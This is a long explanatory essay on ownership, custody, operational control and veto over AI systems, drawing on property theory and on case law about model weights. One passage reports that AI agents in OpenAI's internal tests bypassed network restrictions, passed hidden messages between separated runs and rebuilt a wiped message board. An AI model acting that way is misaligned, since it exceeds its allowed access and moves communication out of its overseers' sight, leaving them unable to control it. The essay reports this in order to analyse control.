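# Ownership, custody, operational control and veto: four forms of command over AI

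## The parts of a frontier AI system and the four ways of commanding it

Command over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability to determine what the system does, or to stop it from doing anything, against the will of another claimant. Different actors can hold its four forms. For example, a company may own a model (title) that a cloud provider keeps on servers abroad (custody), while a government department uses it (operational control) and a regulator has the power to forbid the service (veto).

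The same division is familiar from land, ships, companies and armies. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is odder than any of those because part of it is a file, which anyone who has it can copy. The rest is machinery, electricity and people, which anyone else has to buy, hire or take from somebody.

### What a model needs before it can act

Training a model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well. Anyone who has the file of weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model. Engineers call running a model "inference".

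Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful example because so many of its parts are public. Moonshot AI's published description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. Spheron, a cloud computing company, puts the file at about 1,561 gigabytes. It fits on a single two-terabyte drive, and a ten-gigabit network line could transfer it in roughly twenty minutes. Producing such a file is expensive. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both early frontier models.

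Someone who obtains the weights skips that expense. According to RAND, they then need only the computing power for inference and the network's architecture, or layout, which they may be able to infer from the weights. A leak is irreversible, and guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company posted its newer flagship on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November. Models like these, whose weights anyone can download, with or without licence conditions, are called open-weight models.

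The file does nothing until an operator loads it into the memory of accelerators, specialised chips that are usually graphics processors (GPUs). In nearly every layer, Kimi K3 has 896 sub-networks, or "experts", and selects 16 of them for each fragment of text, so it uses only 104 billion of its weights on any one fragment. All 2.8 trillion must still be in memory, because the next fragment may need different ones. vLLM is an open-source program for running language models. According to its release notes, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the easiest set-up is eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. The model barely fits in one machine with eight B300s, and it needs at least sixteen of Nvidia's B200 chips.

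Accelerators need power, cooling and a network connection. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, puts large AI sites at tens to hundreds of megawatts each and reports that air cooling alone fails once a rack draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts. A site with too little grid capacity or cooling water cannot use its chips. Cruzes, an engineer at the network-equipment maker Ciena, concludes that infrastructure now sets the limit on who can run AI at all. This is persuasive for training, which runs thousands of accelerators in step, and for serving millions of people. It is less persuasive for a ministry that wants one model for its own staff, since a single eight-chip machine fits in a well-cooled server room. Inference is also easier to move than training, because an operator can repeat it at a second site that has room.

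Serving software connects the chips to the user. It loads the weights, queues requests, keeps track of long conversations and turns the model's output into something another program can read. Copying it costs nothing, and for open-weight models much of it is free, but making it work is harder. Kimi K3 stores earlier parts of a conversation in an unusual way, so vLLM's engineers had to redesign how their program saves and reuses them. On the day of release, only their ready-made software packages worked, because the underlying components were too tangled for users to assemble themselves. Moonshot AI contributed a key piece of code, an outside programmer made it faster, and vLLM's engineers checked and adopted the improvement within a day. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would not get this kind of help.

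The serving software also determines whose words count as instructions. A language model receives one long sequence of text fragments. The software assembles this sequence from the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the user's message, separated by special markers. For Kimi K3, vLLM keeps these markers apart from anything users or tools supply, which it treats as ordinary content, so a passage that a user types to look like a system prompt is still part of the user's message. The person who runs the server can rewrite the system prompt, while users can only try to find wording that gets round it.

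An AI model only produces text, so to use a tool, such as a database search or email, it writes a request in a fixed format. An ordinary program carries out the request if its rules allow it, and those rules are the tool permissions. Credentials are the passwords and cryptographic keys that open the database or the mail account, along with the administrator accounts that let a person change the prompt or shut down the servers. A password is quick to copy, but the organisation that issued it can cancel it and so disable every copy, whereas nobody can cancel a copied file of weights.

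The last part of the system is the people who know how to build it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, compare stealing a model's weights with stealing the know-how behind it. A thief who has the weights can immediately run the model or retrain it for other purposes. Know-how lets a thief build future models, but only if they have the computing power, data and engineering talent to apply it. Some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a short conversation, while others take up tens of thousands of lines of code or exist only in the experience of a few researchers. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, so someone who has only the weights soon faces rivals whose models cost far less to make.

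Weights, serving software, prompts and tool descriptions can be copied at almost no cost, so a second party can have them without the first losing them. Accelerators, buildings, grid connections and experienced staff cannot be copied, so if a government seizes a hall of servers, the previous holder loses it.

### Whose is it, who has it, who directs it, who can stop it

Title is the legal claim to own a thing, enforceable through courts. One AI system usually involves several titles, covering the building, the servers and whatever property the law recognises in the weights. The jurists Wesley Hohfeld and Tony Honoré showed that ownership divides further.

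Custody is physical possession, lawful or not, of the machines or storage that hold a model. A cloud company has custody of the models its customers keep on its servers, and a thief has custody of a model on a stolen drive. Because model files can be copied, any number of parties can have custody of the same model at once. If the file is encrypted, a custodian may be unable to read it.

Operational control is the ability to direct what a running model does from day to day. Whoever has it writes the system prompt, sets the tool permissions and assigns tasks. It does not require possession of the model's weights. RAND observed that most uses of a model can be carried out without freely reading the weights, and a customer can direct a model for years through an online interface without having a copy of them.

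A veto is the power to block a model's release or use, or to halt the model, without the power to direct it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rocket launch. The launch team asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, but the engineer who calls it has no say in where the rocket flies.

One actor can hold several of these forms of command, and some tend to occur together. A cloud company that can cut the power to its own servers has a veto because it has custody, whatever the terms of its contract.

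### Having the right and having the ability

Each of the four has a legal side and a factual side.

| Form | The legal right | The factual ability |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A court would recognise the claim | Officials where the machines stand enforce the court's order |
| Custody | A contract, lease or licence permits the holder to keep the machines or the file | The holder has them, and can copy the file or switch the machines off |
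| Operational control | A contract, statute or chain of command authorises someone to give instructions | That person's credentials work, and the model does as instructed |
| Veto | A statute or contract clause entitles someone to forbid the use | The use stops when that person forbids it |

Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which covers what an actor can actually observe, decide and carry out. Under this distinction, ownership is a legal form of command and operational control is a factual one. But legal rights and actual power can also differ within each form. A thief has custody with no right to it, and an owner may win in court but find that nobody in the country where the servers are located will enforce the judgment.

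Operational control can fail in the same way even for a developer that also has title and custody. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and passed messages between test runs that should have stayed separate. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, and the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Nobody disputed OpenAI's right to direct the agents. The company did eventually stop the incident, so it could still halt the system after losing the ability to direct it.

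Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tried out "is a claim, not a fact". This test for vetoes is a little too strict as a general rule, since a power can be real before anyone exercises it, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the veto. They also separate technical control, meaning that somebody could monitor or stop the system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. The distinction matters because an off switch is of little use if the person in charge of it learns of the problem too late.

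Legal rights still matter. A regulator with no access to any server can end a service if the company's directors expect fines or prison for ignoring an order. A legal right takes effect through the people who act on it, so its strength depends on where those people are and what they stand to lose.

### Why "control" hides disagreements

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who controls AI and consider several answers: the person who acts on a system's advice, lawmakers, governments, the laboratories, investors, the AI itself, agents still carrying out an old instruction, or no one. Nearly all of these answers are defensible, because each refers to a different power. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, prevent or interrupt the action in time, and answer for failing to do so. Cruzes uses "operational control" for something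 closer to running a system than stopping it: observing the system, making decisions, validating them and acting within local limits. A ministry with excellent engineers and nobody in a position to say no would have control by Cruzes's definition but not by Rosenbacke and colleagues', even if the two works agreed on every fact about it.

The word "sovereign" causes the same trouble in diplomacy. The Trump administration has offered to help other countries build "sovereign AI" with American technology. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) reports that partner countries decide how these systems are configured and what rules govern their use, while the underlying advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control. A minister who calls such a system sovereign is talking about operational control, while a critic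 who calls it dependent is talking about title, custody or the chance of a foreign veto. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains more generally that policymakers lack a language for "partial sovereignty", which is what countries build in practice.

Command is narrower than control in either sense. It concerns ability, so a right counts towards it only as far as other people act on that right. It is also relative to an opponent. A company may have command of a model against its own customers but not against the state where its servers are located. Command can be observed only in a conflict, because while everyone wants the same thing from a system, no one can tell who would get their way if they disagreed.

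### An invented case with four actors

Suppose a developer in country A has trained a model and owns the weights. In country B, a cloud company holds the servers that store the weights. A ministry in country C directs the running model. Its customs officers use the model to read cargo declarations and choose which containers to open, and its staff write the system prompt and decide which databases the model may search. A regulator in country A can forbid the service.

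For two years nothing goes wrong, and each of the four could claim with some truth to control the system. Then A and C fall out over trade, and the regulator forbids the service. The developer tells the ministry that their contract is over. The ministry replies that its ports cannot work without the model and keeps sending it declarations. The developer writes to the cloud company demanding that it delete the weights, and the ministry writes demanding that it keep the servers running. The government of country B has no dispute with either side.

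Who commands the system depends largely on facts that the case leaves open. The cloud company may be able to read the weights, or only to store them. It may do business in country A, where the regulator could fine it, or have no business or assets there. The case also doesn't say who can cancel the ministry's credentials, or whether the ministry has its own copy of the weights, its own accelerators, and engineers who can get the model running on them.

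## Property as a bundle of separable rights

In the customs dispute, the developer would probably first point out that it owns the model. This would not settle much, because lawyers and philosophers have disagreed for over a century about what ownership consists of. Many of them think it is a bundle of separate legal relations, or "sticks", that different people can hold. Others think its core is the right to exclude everyone else, and that the rest follows from this right. The disagreement affects how much command the owner of an AI model keeps once other people house, direct and regulate it.

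### Hohfeld's eight relations

The analysis behind the bundle view comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that lawyers used "property" for both a physical object and the legal interest in it, and often switched between the two mid-argument. In one of his examples, X says that he has transferred his watch to Y, which may mean that he handed it over or that Y now owns it although X still has it. "Transferred" is even less clear when applied to a model. A developer that has "transferred" its weights to a ministry may have sent a copy, sold its rights or done both, and in each case it may still have the file.

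Hohfeld replaced such words with eight concepts in four pairs. Each pair describes a relation between two persons, with one concept for each side. The table follows the definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* and applies them to the customs case, with some contract terms added.

| Relation | Correlative | What the pair means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | B owes it to A to do something, or not to do it | The cloud company has promised the developer not to copy the weights |
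| Privilege, or liberty | No-right | A has no duty to B to refrain from an act, so B cannot demand that A refrain | The ministry may run cargo declarations through the model, and the developer has no right to object |
| Power | Liability | A can change B's legal position | The developer may cancel the contract at a month's notice, which would end the ministry's privilege |
| Immunity | Disability | B cannot change A's legal position | While the contract lasts, the developer cannot add new restrictions on the ministry's use |

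As Munzer (2011) explains in *A Bundle Theorist Holds On to His Collection of Sticks*, "liability" here means exposure to a change in one's legal position, not an obligation to pay damages. A privilege also differs from a claim. A ministry that has only a privilege to use the model has no legal complaint if the servers break down. To insist on service, it needs a claim, which means that somebody must have promised to keep the model running.

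Powers and immunities are second-order relations because they change or protect claims and privileges. A regulator's veto is a power because the regulator can issue an order that replaces the developer's privilege of offering the service with a duty to stop. Custody is not in the table because it is a physical fact. Hohfeld insisted on separating legal relations from the facts that give rise to them, and he warned that "power" can mean either a legal power or a physical capacity.

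### Honoré's eleven incidents

Hohfeld's scheme does not specify which relations make up ownership. In his 1961 essay "Ownership", the Oxford jurist Tony Honoré listed eleven "standard incidents", the features that ownership has in an ordinary case, such as owning an umbrella. Honoré did not intend the list as a strict definition, and someone can lack some of the incidents and still be an owner.

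Only one of the eleven, the right to possess, is mainly about custody. It is the right to exclusive physical control of the thing. Two are about operational control. The right to use covers the owner's own use, and the right to manage covers decisions about who else may use the thing and how.

Six of the incidents of ownership belong to title. The right to the income entitles the owner to rents and profits, and the right to security is an immunity against expropriation. Transmissibility means that the owner can pass the thing on, and absence of term means that ownership does not expire. Liability to execution means that creditors can take the thing if the owner fails to pay a debt. Ownership also has a residuary character, which means that rights held by others return to the owner when they end, for example when a lease runs out.

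The remaining two are somewhat related to a veto. The right to the capital is the freedom to consume, waste or destroy the thing. It is part of title, but an owner who can destroy the only copy of a model can also end its use. The prohibition on harmful use restricts the owner, and a regulator can base a veto on such a rule. Most later theorists drop this prohibition from the list, on the grounds that everyone has a duty not to harm others, whether or not they own anything.

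More than half of the incidents concern title, and a veto over somebody else's property hardly appears. One would expect this from a list of what owners have, because a regulator can hold a veto without owning anything.

### A ladder of rights from fisheries

The political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom needed finer categories than "owner" and "non-owner" to describe people who share fisheries and other natural resources, so in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992) they distinguished five rights. Access is the right to enter the resource, and withdrawal is the right to take something from it, such as fish. Management is the right to regulate how people use the resource and to improve it. Exclusion is the right to decide who has access. Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

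An authorised user has only the rights of access and withdrawal. A claimant also has management, a proprietor adds exclusion, and an owner adds alienation. Schlager and Ostrom considered management, exclusion and alienation especially important because people who hold these rights help decide what rights others will have in future. Someone can therefore have much influence over a fishery without being able to sell it.

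On a hosted model, anyone with an account has access, and withdrawal means obtaining the model's answers. Management includes writing the system prompt, and exclusion means issuing and cancelling accounts. On this scale the customs ministry is a claimant, because it directs the model for its own purposes but cannot decide who else may use it. The analogy with fish works well for hardware, since an hour of accelerator time used by one customer is unavailable to others. It fails for weights, because a fisher takes only the catch, while a customer who downloads the weights has the whole model and can give anyone else access to it.

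### When a contract does not cover a new use

No contract can list everything that people may later want to do with an asset. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), therefore defined ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which they called the residual right of control. Hart and John Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), described it as the power to exclude others from using the asset, which strengthens the owner's position whenever the parties have to bargain again.

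Suppose the ministry's contract covers reading cargo declarations but does not mention ships' crew lists. A year later, its staff want the model to check crew lists for forged papers. The new use would be worth $10 million to the ministry, but it would first have to spend $6 million scanning old records, which would be useless without the model.

If the developer has residual control, it can wait until the ministry has spent the money and then ask for a share of the benefit in return for its permission. With an even split, each side gets $5 million, and the ministry is $1 million worse off than if it had done nothing. Officials who foresee this will not start the project, although it would produce a net gain of $4 million. If the ministry has residual control, it goes ahead because it keeps the whole gain.

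The same reasoning can favour the developer, which has less incentive to improve the model if the ministry can put the improvements to new uses without paying for them. Roughly, the theory assigns residual control to the side whose investment matters more. An AI service also has several assets, so it can have several holders of residual control. Even if the ministry could decide on new uses of the weights, the cloud company might refuse to process personal data about sailors on its servers, because its own contract does not cover that either.

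### From divisible ownership to disputed command

These theories support an argument about AI that has four steps:

1. Ownership consists of legal relations that people can separate.
2. Rivals can hold different parts of it at the same time.
3. The parts that an owner has given up may include those that decide a conflict.
4. Therefore, to know who owns an AI system is not yet to know who commands it.

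Everyday law amply supports the claim that ownership is divisible. A tenant possesses a house while the landlord collects the rent, and a trustee has the right to possess property but may not use it for their own benefit. The customs case shows rivals holding different parts. The weakest claim is that owners may give up the decisive parts, and people who argue this way often leave it unstated. If owners always kept whatever decides a conflict, finding the owner would be enough to know who would prevail. Grossman, Hart and Moore give some reason to suspect that owners do keep it, since on their definition the owner decides everything the contract leaves open.

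In its full form, bundle theory claims more than the four steps of this argument require. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that when several people have rights in one thing, it is meaningless to ask which of them is the real owner. Under the four steps, the developer in the customs case can be the real owner of the weights and still lose the dispute.

### The case for exclusion

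The legal philosopher James Penner has argued for nearly three decades that property is not a bundle. As Rostill explains in *The Pluralities of Property* (2024), Penner thinks that the owner of land or goods has a right to immediate, exclusive possession, a power to let other people in, and a power to give the thing away. In his original account, the three belong together because the same human interest, in deciding for oneself how to use things, justifies them all. Penner describes the right to exclude as "like a gate, not a wall", since the owner can let others in. He compares it to the right not to be touched, which would make ordinary human relationships impossible if nobody could waive it.

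Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, two American scholars of property law, reach a similar view by considering how much people need to know to respect property. A passer-by can leave a parked car alone without knowing who owns it, who has borrowed it or what they need it for. Smith (2011), in *Property Is Not Just a Bundle of Rights*, argues that legal systems therefore start with a simple boundary around a thing and add detailed rules only where particular conflicts require them. The law need not define each of an owner's uses, because keeping others out protects them all. Smith also denies that the sticks are independent. If the public gets a right to roam across a field, the farmer's right to grow crops there is worth less. He compares property to a diamond, which is made of carbon atoms, like graphite, but is hard because of how they are arranged.

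If Penner, Merrill and Smith are right, the developer in the customs case has only given the ministry access, which it can withdraw. Identifying the owner would then help a great deal in finding out who has command. Smith's point about interacting sticks also applies to AI, since a developer that lets a customer retrain a model may make its own restrictions on use harder to enforce.

In defense of the bundle theory, Munzer gives the example of a public park, which people may have a right to use although they cannot exclude anybody from it. He argues that the right to use and the power to transfer are too important to treat as offshoots of exclusion, and that a cluster of relations describes intangible property better than a single right. *Back to Bundles* (2014) directly answers the diamond comparison. Bundle theorists can accept that rights come in regular clumps for good practical reasons.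 They deny only that the clumps are necessary. For example, many cities forbid owners to split a building plot, but nothing in the nature of property requires such a rule.

This last reply is the more useful for AI, because what holds the rights together differs between hardware and weights. A locked server hall keeps possession, use and management together, since nobody can work on the machines without physical or network access. No such lock exists for a file once two people have copies. Penner came to accept that intangible property, such as a debt, involves no right to exclude. On his later view, the creditor has a right that outsiders cannot normally extinguish, and a power to transfer it. Weights do not fit this description well either, because a stranger who publishes a secret model may leave the developer's legal rights intact, but the developer no longer has the model to itself.

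Neither side denies that owners can let others use what they own, so the dispute does not affect the first two steps of the argument. It does show that the third depends on whether the owner can still cut off their access. A developer that runs the model for its customers usually can. If the ministry has a copy on its own machines, the developer may have only a legal right to do so.

### What an owner can in fact enjoy

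In that situation, the developer lacks what the economist Yoram Barzel called economic rights. *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* (1989) distinguishes these from legal rights, which the state recognises and enforces. A person's economic right in a good is the ability, in expected terms, to benefit from it directly or by exchanging it. Legal rights usually strengthen economic rights but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. A thief, for example, has some economic rights in stolen goods, even if they are insecure.

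"In expected terms" means that the strength of an economic right depends on probabilities. Suppose a customer abroad must pay the developer $10 million if it secretly copies the weights. If the developer has a one in five chance of discovering a copy, and then a one in two chance of collecting the money, its claim is worth $1 million on average, before legal costs. The customer's economic right to make copies is correspondingly strong, although it has no legal right to do so.

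Barzel also thought that people leave some features of an asset without a clear owner because measuring and policing every feature costs too much. Others then capture the value of those features. For instance, a customer who pays a flat monthly fee for a model might use its answers to train a competing one, gaining something the price did not cover.

Hohfeld would probably have objected to the term "economic right", because it blends the legal and the physical, which he warned against. The distinction is still useful, provided that nobody confuses Barzel's concept, which is about who benefits from a thing, with command, which is about who decides what it does. A developer may earn fees for years from a model that a foreign ministry directs, and a regulator that can halt the service may get nothing from it.

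### Dividing the system instead of the rights

*Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides the AI system itself into eight components: compute (including the electricity supply), data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. It objects to calling a whole system "open" or "closed", since each component can be more or less open. Meta, for example, has published the weights of its Llama models but not their training data, and its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts but keeps the weights private.

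Nobel and colleagues come closest to the bundle view of property in their account of compute. A few companies own most of the advanced accelerators, and many others rent time on them, subject to prices, priorities and contract terms. They write that this arrangement "separates ownership from use". They also show that components depend on each other. For example, an open application built on a closed model has all of that model's limits. Smith made a similar point about the sticks in the bundle, although the links between the parts of an AI system are often technical.

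The scheme is useful for finding out who can inspect, use or change a component, but less useful for finding out who would win a dispute, because two actors can have the same access to a model while only one of them can cut the other off. Nobel and colleagues use "operational controls" to mean content filters, moderation tools and similar layers, not the ability to assign tasks to the model. The components do not include legal title or the country where the servers stand. Regulators appear as one group of stakeholders, who indeed "do not control the technology directly", but a veto does not require direct control. An account of command would have to record, for each component, who has title to it, who has custody, who directs it and who can block it.

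### The incidents applied to hardware and weights

Honoré's incidents fit accelerators and servers about as well as they fit other physical objects. Several of them fit model weights badly, whether or not courts treat weights as property, because they assume that when one person has a thing, another does not. The right to possess, the right to the capital, liability to execution and residuary character have no clear counterpart for a file that people can copy. Security and transmissibility apply only in part. A model's owner can get closer to the ordinary case by making sure that no one else ever has a readable copy, but its position then depends on secrecy as well as ownership.

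| Incident | Accelerators and servers | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | One party at a time has physical control | No clear counterpart: any number of parties can have a complete copy |
| Right to use | One user's job takes up capacity that others need | Everyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model at once |
| Right to manage | The operator decides whose jobs run | The developer can manage its own service, but needs the law or other people's cooperation to manage copies elsewhere |
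| Right to the income | Rent for computing time | Fees, for as long as customers cannot get the same model more cheaply from someone else |
| Right to the capital | The owner can wear out or scrap the machines | No clear counterpart: deleting one copy leaves the others |
| Right to security | A government that seizes the machines deprives the owner of them | A government can take a copy and leave the owner's copy in place |
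| Transmissibility | The buyer gets the machines and the seller loses them | The seller can sign over its rights and still have the file |
| Absence of term | Ownership has no end date, but the chips wear out | The file does not wear out, but better models reduce its value |
| Prohibition on harmful use | Inspectors can visit a known site | Inspectors would have to find every copy in use |
| Liability to execution | Creditors can seize the machines and sell them | No clear counterpart: creditors who seize a copy cannot be sure that the debtor has no other |
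| Residuary character | The machines go back to the owner when a lease ends | No clear counterpart: nothing has to come back, and the owner must rely on the customer to delete its copy |

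## Who legally owns model weights

An accelerator is a chattel, the common-law term for a movable object. Its owner can sell it, lease it or pledge it to a lender. For example, the American cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 against its Nvidia chips. If someone steals a server, a court can send an officer to recover it.

No American, EU or British statute assigns model weights to a category of property, so a developer that wants a court's help has to fit them into a category made for something else. Four categories could plausibly apply.

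| Category | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Probably none, for lack of a human author | Probably none, for the same reason | Possible, under a rule on computer-generated works |
| Trade secret | Yes, while the weights stay secret | Yes, while the weights stay secret | Yes, while the weights stay secret |
| Database right | Does not exist | Doubtful, and closed to most American companies | Doubtful, and closed to most foreign companies |
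| Personal property | Varies by state | Varies by member state | Unsettled, though an Act of 2025 removed one obstacle |

### Whether the weights have an author

Copyright may not cover model weights, because it protects what an author creates, and weights are generated through training rather than written by a person. If it did apply, it would suit developers well, because it arises automatically, lasts for decades and continues after publication.

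In the leading American case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in an image that a program he had built, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The case is over, but the question may return, because a refusal to hear an appeal is not a ruling on the merits, as the law firm Hicks Johnson notes in *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question*. It was also an easy case because Thaler had named the machine as the author, so the judges did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough for copyright.

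In January 2025, in the second part of its report on AI, the Copyright Office concluded that "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make a user the author of what an AI system produces, according to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). Its test, quoted in The TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office*, is whether a human controls the expressive elements of the work. The Office was writing about outputs, but weights fare no better under this test. An engineer who picks the training data and the learning rate sets the conditions for the result, much as a user does with a prompt, and has even less idea what the individual numbers will be. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, likewise attributes weights to training and not to human authorship. It describes human-written code as protectable, but a model's overall design as an idea,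 which copyright is unlikely to cover.

A developer could claim copyright in model weights by analogy with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court accepted a portrait of Oscar Wilde as the photographer's own work, although a camera had made the image, because the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the light and background. AI engineers also make many choices, and some write thousands of sample answers to shape a model's manner. However, they cannot foresee the weights that training will produce in the way the photographer could roughly foresee his picture. Their choices also look more like a method than like expression, and American copyright does not protect methods. The cost of training does not strengthen the claim, because the Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work without creativity earns no copyright.

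EU law probably leads to the same result. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation and reflect free and creative choices. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that the skill and labour of drawing up football fixture lists were not enough by themselves to meet this standard.

UK law is more promising for developers. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copyright in a literary work that a computer generates without a human author belongs to whoever made the necessary arrangements, and lasts fifty years. A company that organised a training run seems to fit that description. It would still have to persuade a judge that a file of numbers is an original literary work. English courts now assess originality by looking for the author's creative choices, and it is hard to see how a work that by definition has no human author could contain any. The British government consulted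 in December 2024 on abolishing the rule on computer-generated works.

### Other people's works inside the weights

A songwriter whose songs were used to train a model may have a stronger copyright claim over its weights than the company that trained it. This depends on whether the weights contain copies of the songs, which is a separate issue from whether the weights are themselves a work that copyright can protect.

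GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court ruled that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). ChatGPT had produced the lyrics without trick prompts, and the judges thought it unnecessary to settle how memorisation works in detail. Meese (*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025) explains that the copyright exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in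 Munich.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left its argument that the imported weights were an "infringing copy" because making them in Britain would have infringed its copyright (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). The judge accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but only if it stores a copy of the work. She found that Stable Diffusion stores no such copy, and wrote that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

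The two rulings differ, but less than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests in describing them as directly contradictory. The Munich judges had a language model that recited the lyrics when asked, while the London judge ruled on evidence about an image model. A British court faced with a model that recites whole songs might well find a stored copy. Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which a High Court judge thought could affect software generally, as Tobitt (2025) reports. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, in the week that Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* appeared, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

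American law is somewhere between the two. The third part of the Copyright Office's report, released in May 2025 as a "pre-publication version", makes the answer depend on the model. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that weights raise a copyright problem if the model has memorised a substantial amount of protected expression. Federal judges in California have disagreed with one another. In 2023 one called the idea that a model is itself an infringing derivative work "nonsensical". In 2024 another allowed a claim to proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used a model someone else had trained.

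These cases may give songwriters and photographers something like a veto, though they cannot give a developer title to its weights. The veto would be limited. The Munich order applies to infrastructure in Germany, so moving the servers abroad might be enough to comply with that part of it. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a similar gap in Britain. The weights of the downloadable Stable Diffusion enter the country, but those behind the web version stay on foreign servers, so even a win for Getty on appeal might not affect the web version.

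### Trade secrets

Developers that keep their weights private rely mainly on trade secret law, which does not require an author. The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business and technical information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 and the British regulations that implemented it have almost the same test. English judges also enforce an older duty of confidence against people who receive information on the understanding that it is private.

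The weights of a closed model easily satisfy this test because they are worth much less once competitors have them. A developer can sell the model's services to millions of people and still keep the weights secret, since customers see only the answers. Trade secret protection needs no registration and has no end date. But a developer that lets hundreds of employees copy the weights freely may have trouble proving that it took reasonable measures to protect them.

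Trade secret law does not prevent anyone from independently building an equally good model, and it no longer protects weights once they are public. After Moonshot AI posted Kimi K3 for anyone to download, the company could no longer call those weights a secret, and any control it kept had to come from its licence. A secret can also lose protection against its owner's will. In 2004 a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the program had spread widely and nobody had shown that it was still secret. The person who first leaks a secret remains liable, but people who find it on the open internet generally are not.

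The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets is of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and later founded another. The material described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. It was not made up of weights, so the case did not test whether weights are a trade secret.

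A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts carried up to ten years each. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

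The case suggests that prosecutors can win convictions for theft more easily than they can prove that a foreign state was behind it. It also shows that a conviction does little for the owner, because restitution of $190,000 is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model, and a prison sentence does not erase what people have learned from the stolen material.

### The database right

The EU gives people who invest in databases a special right, and the United Kingdom has kept its own version since leaving the EU. The right lasts fifteen years and forbids others to extract or reuse a substantial part of a database's contents. The United States has no similar right. In *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024), Sousa e Silva asked whether the right could cover weights, given that no one writes them individually.

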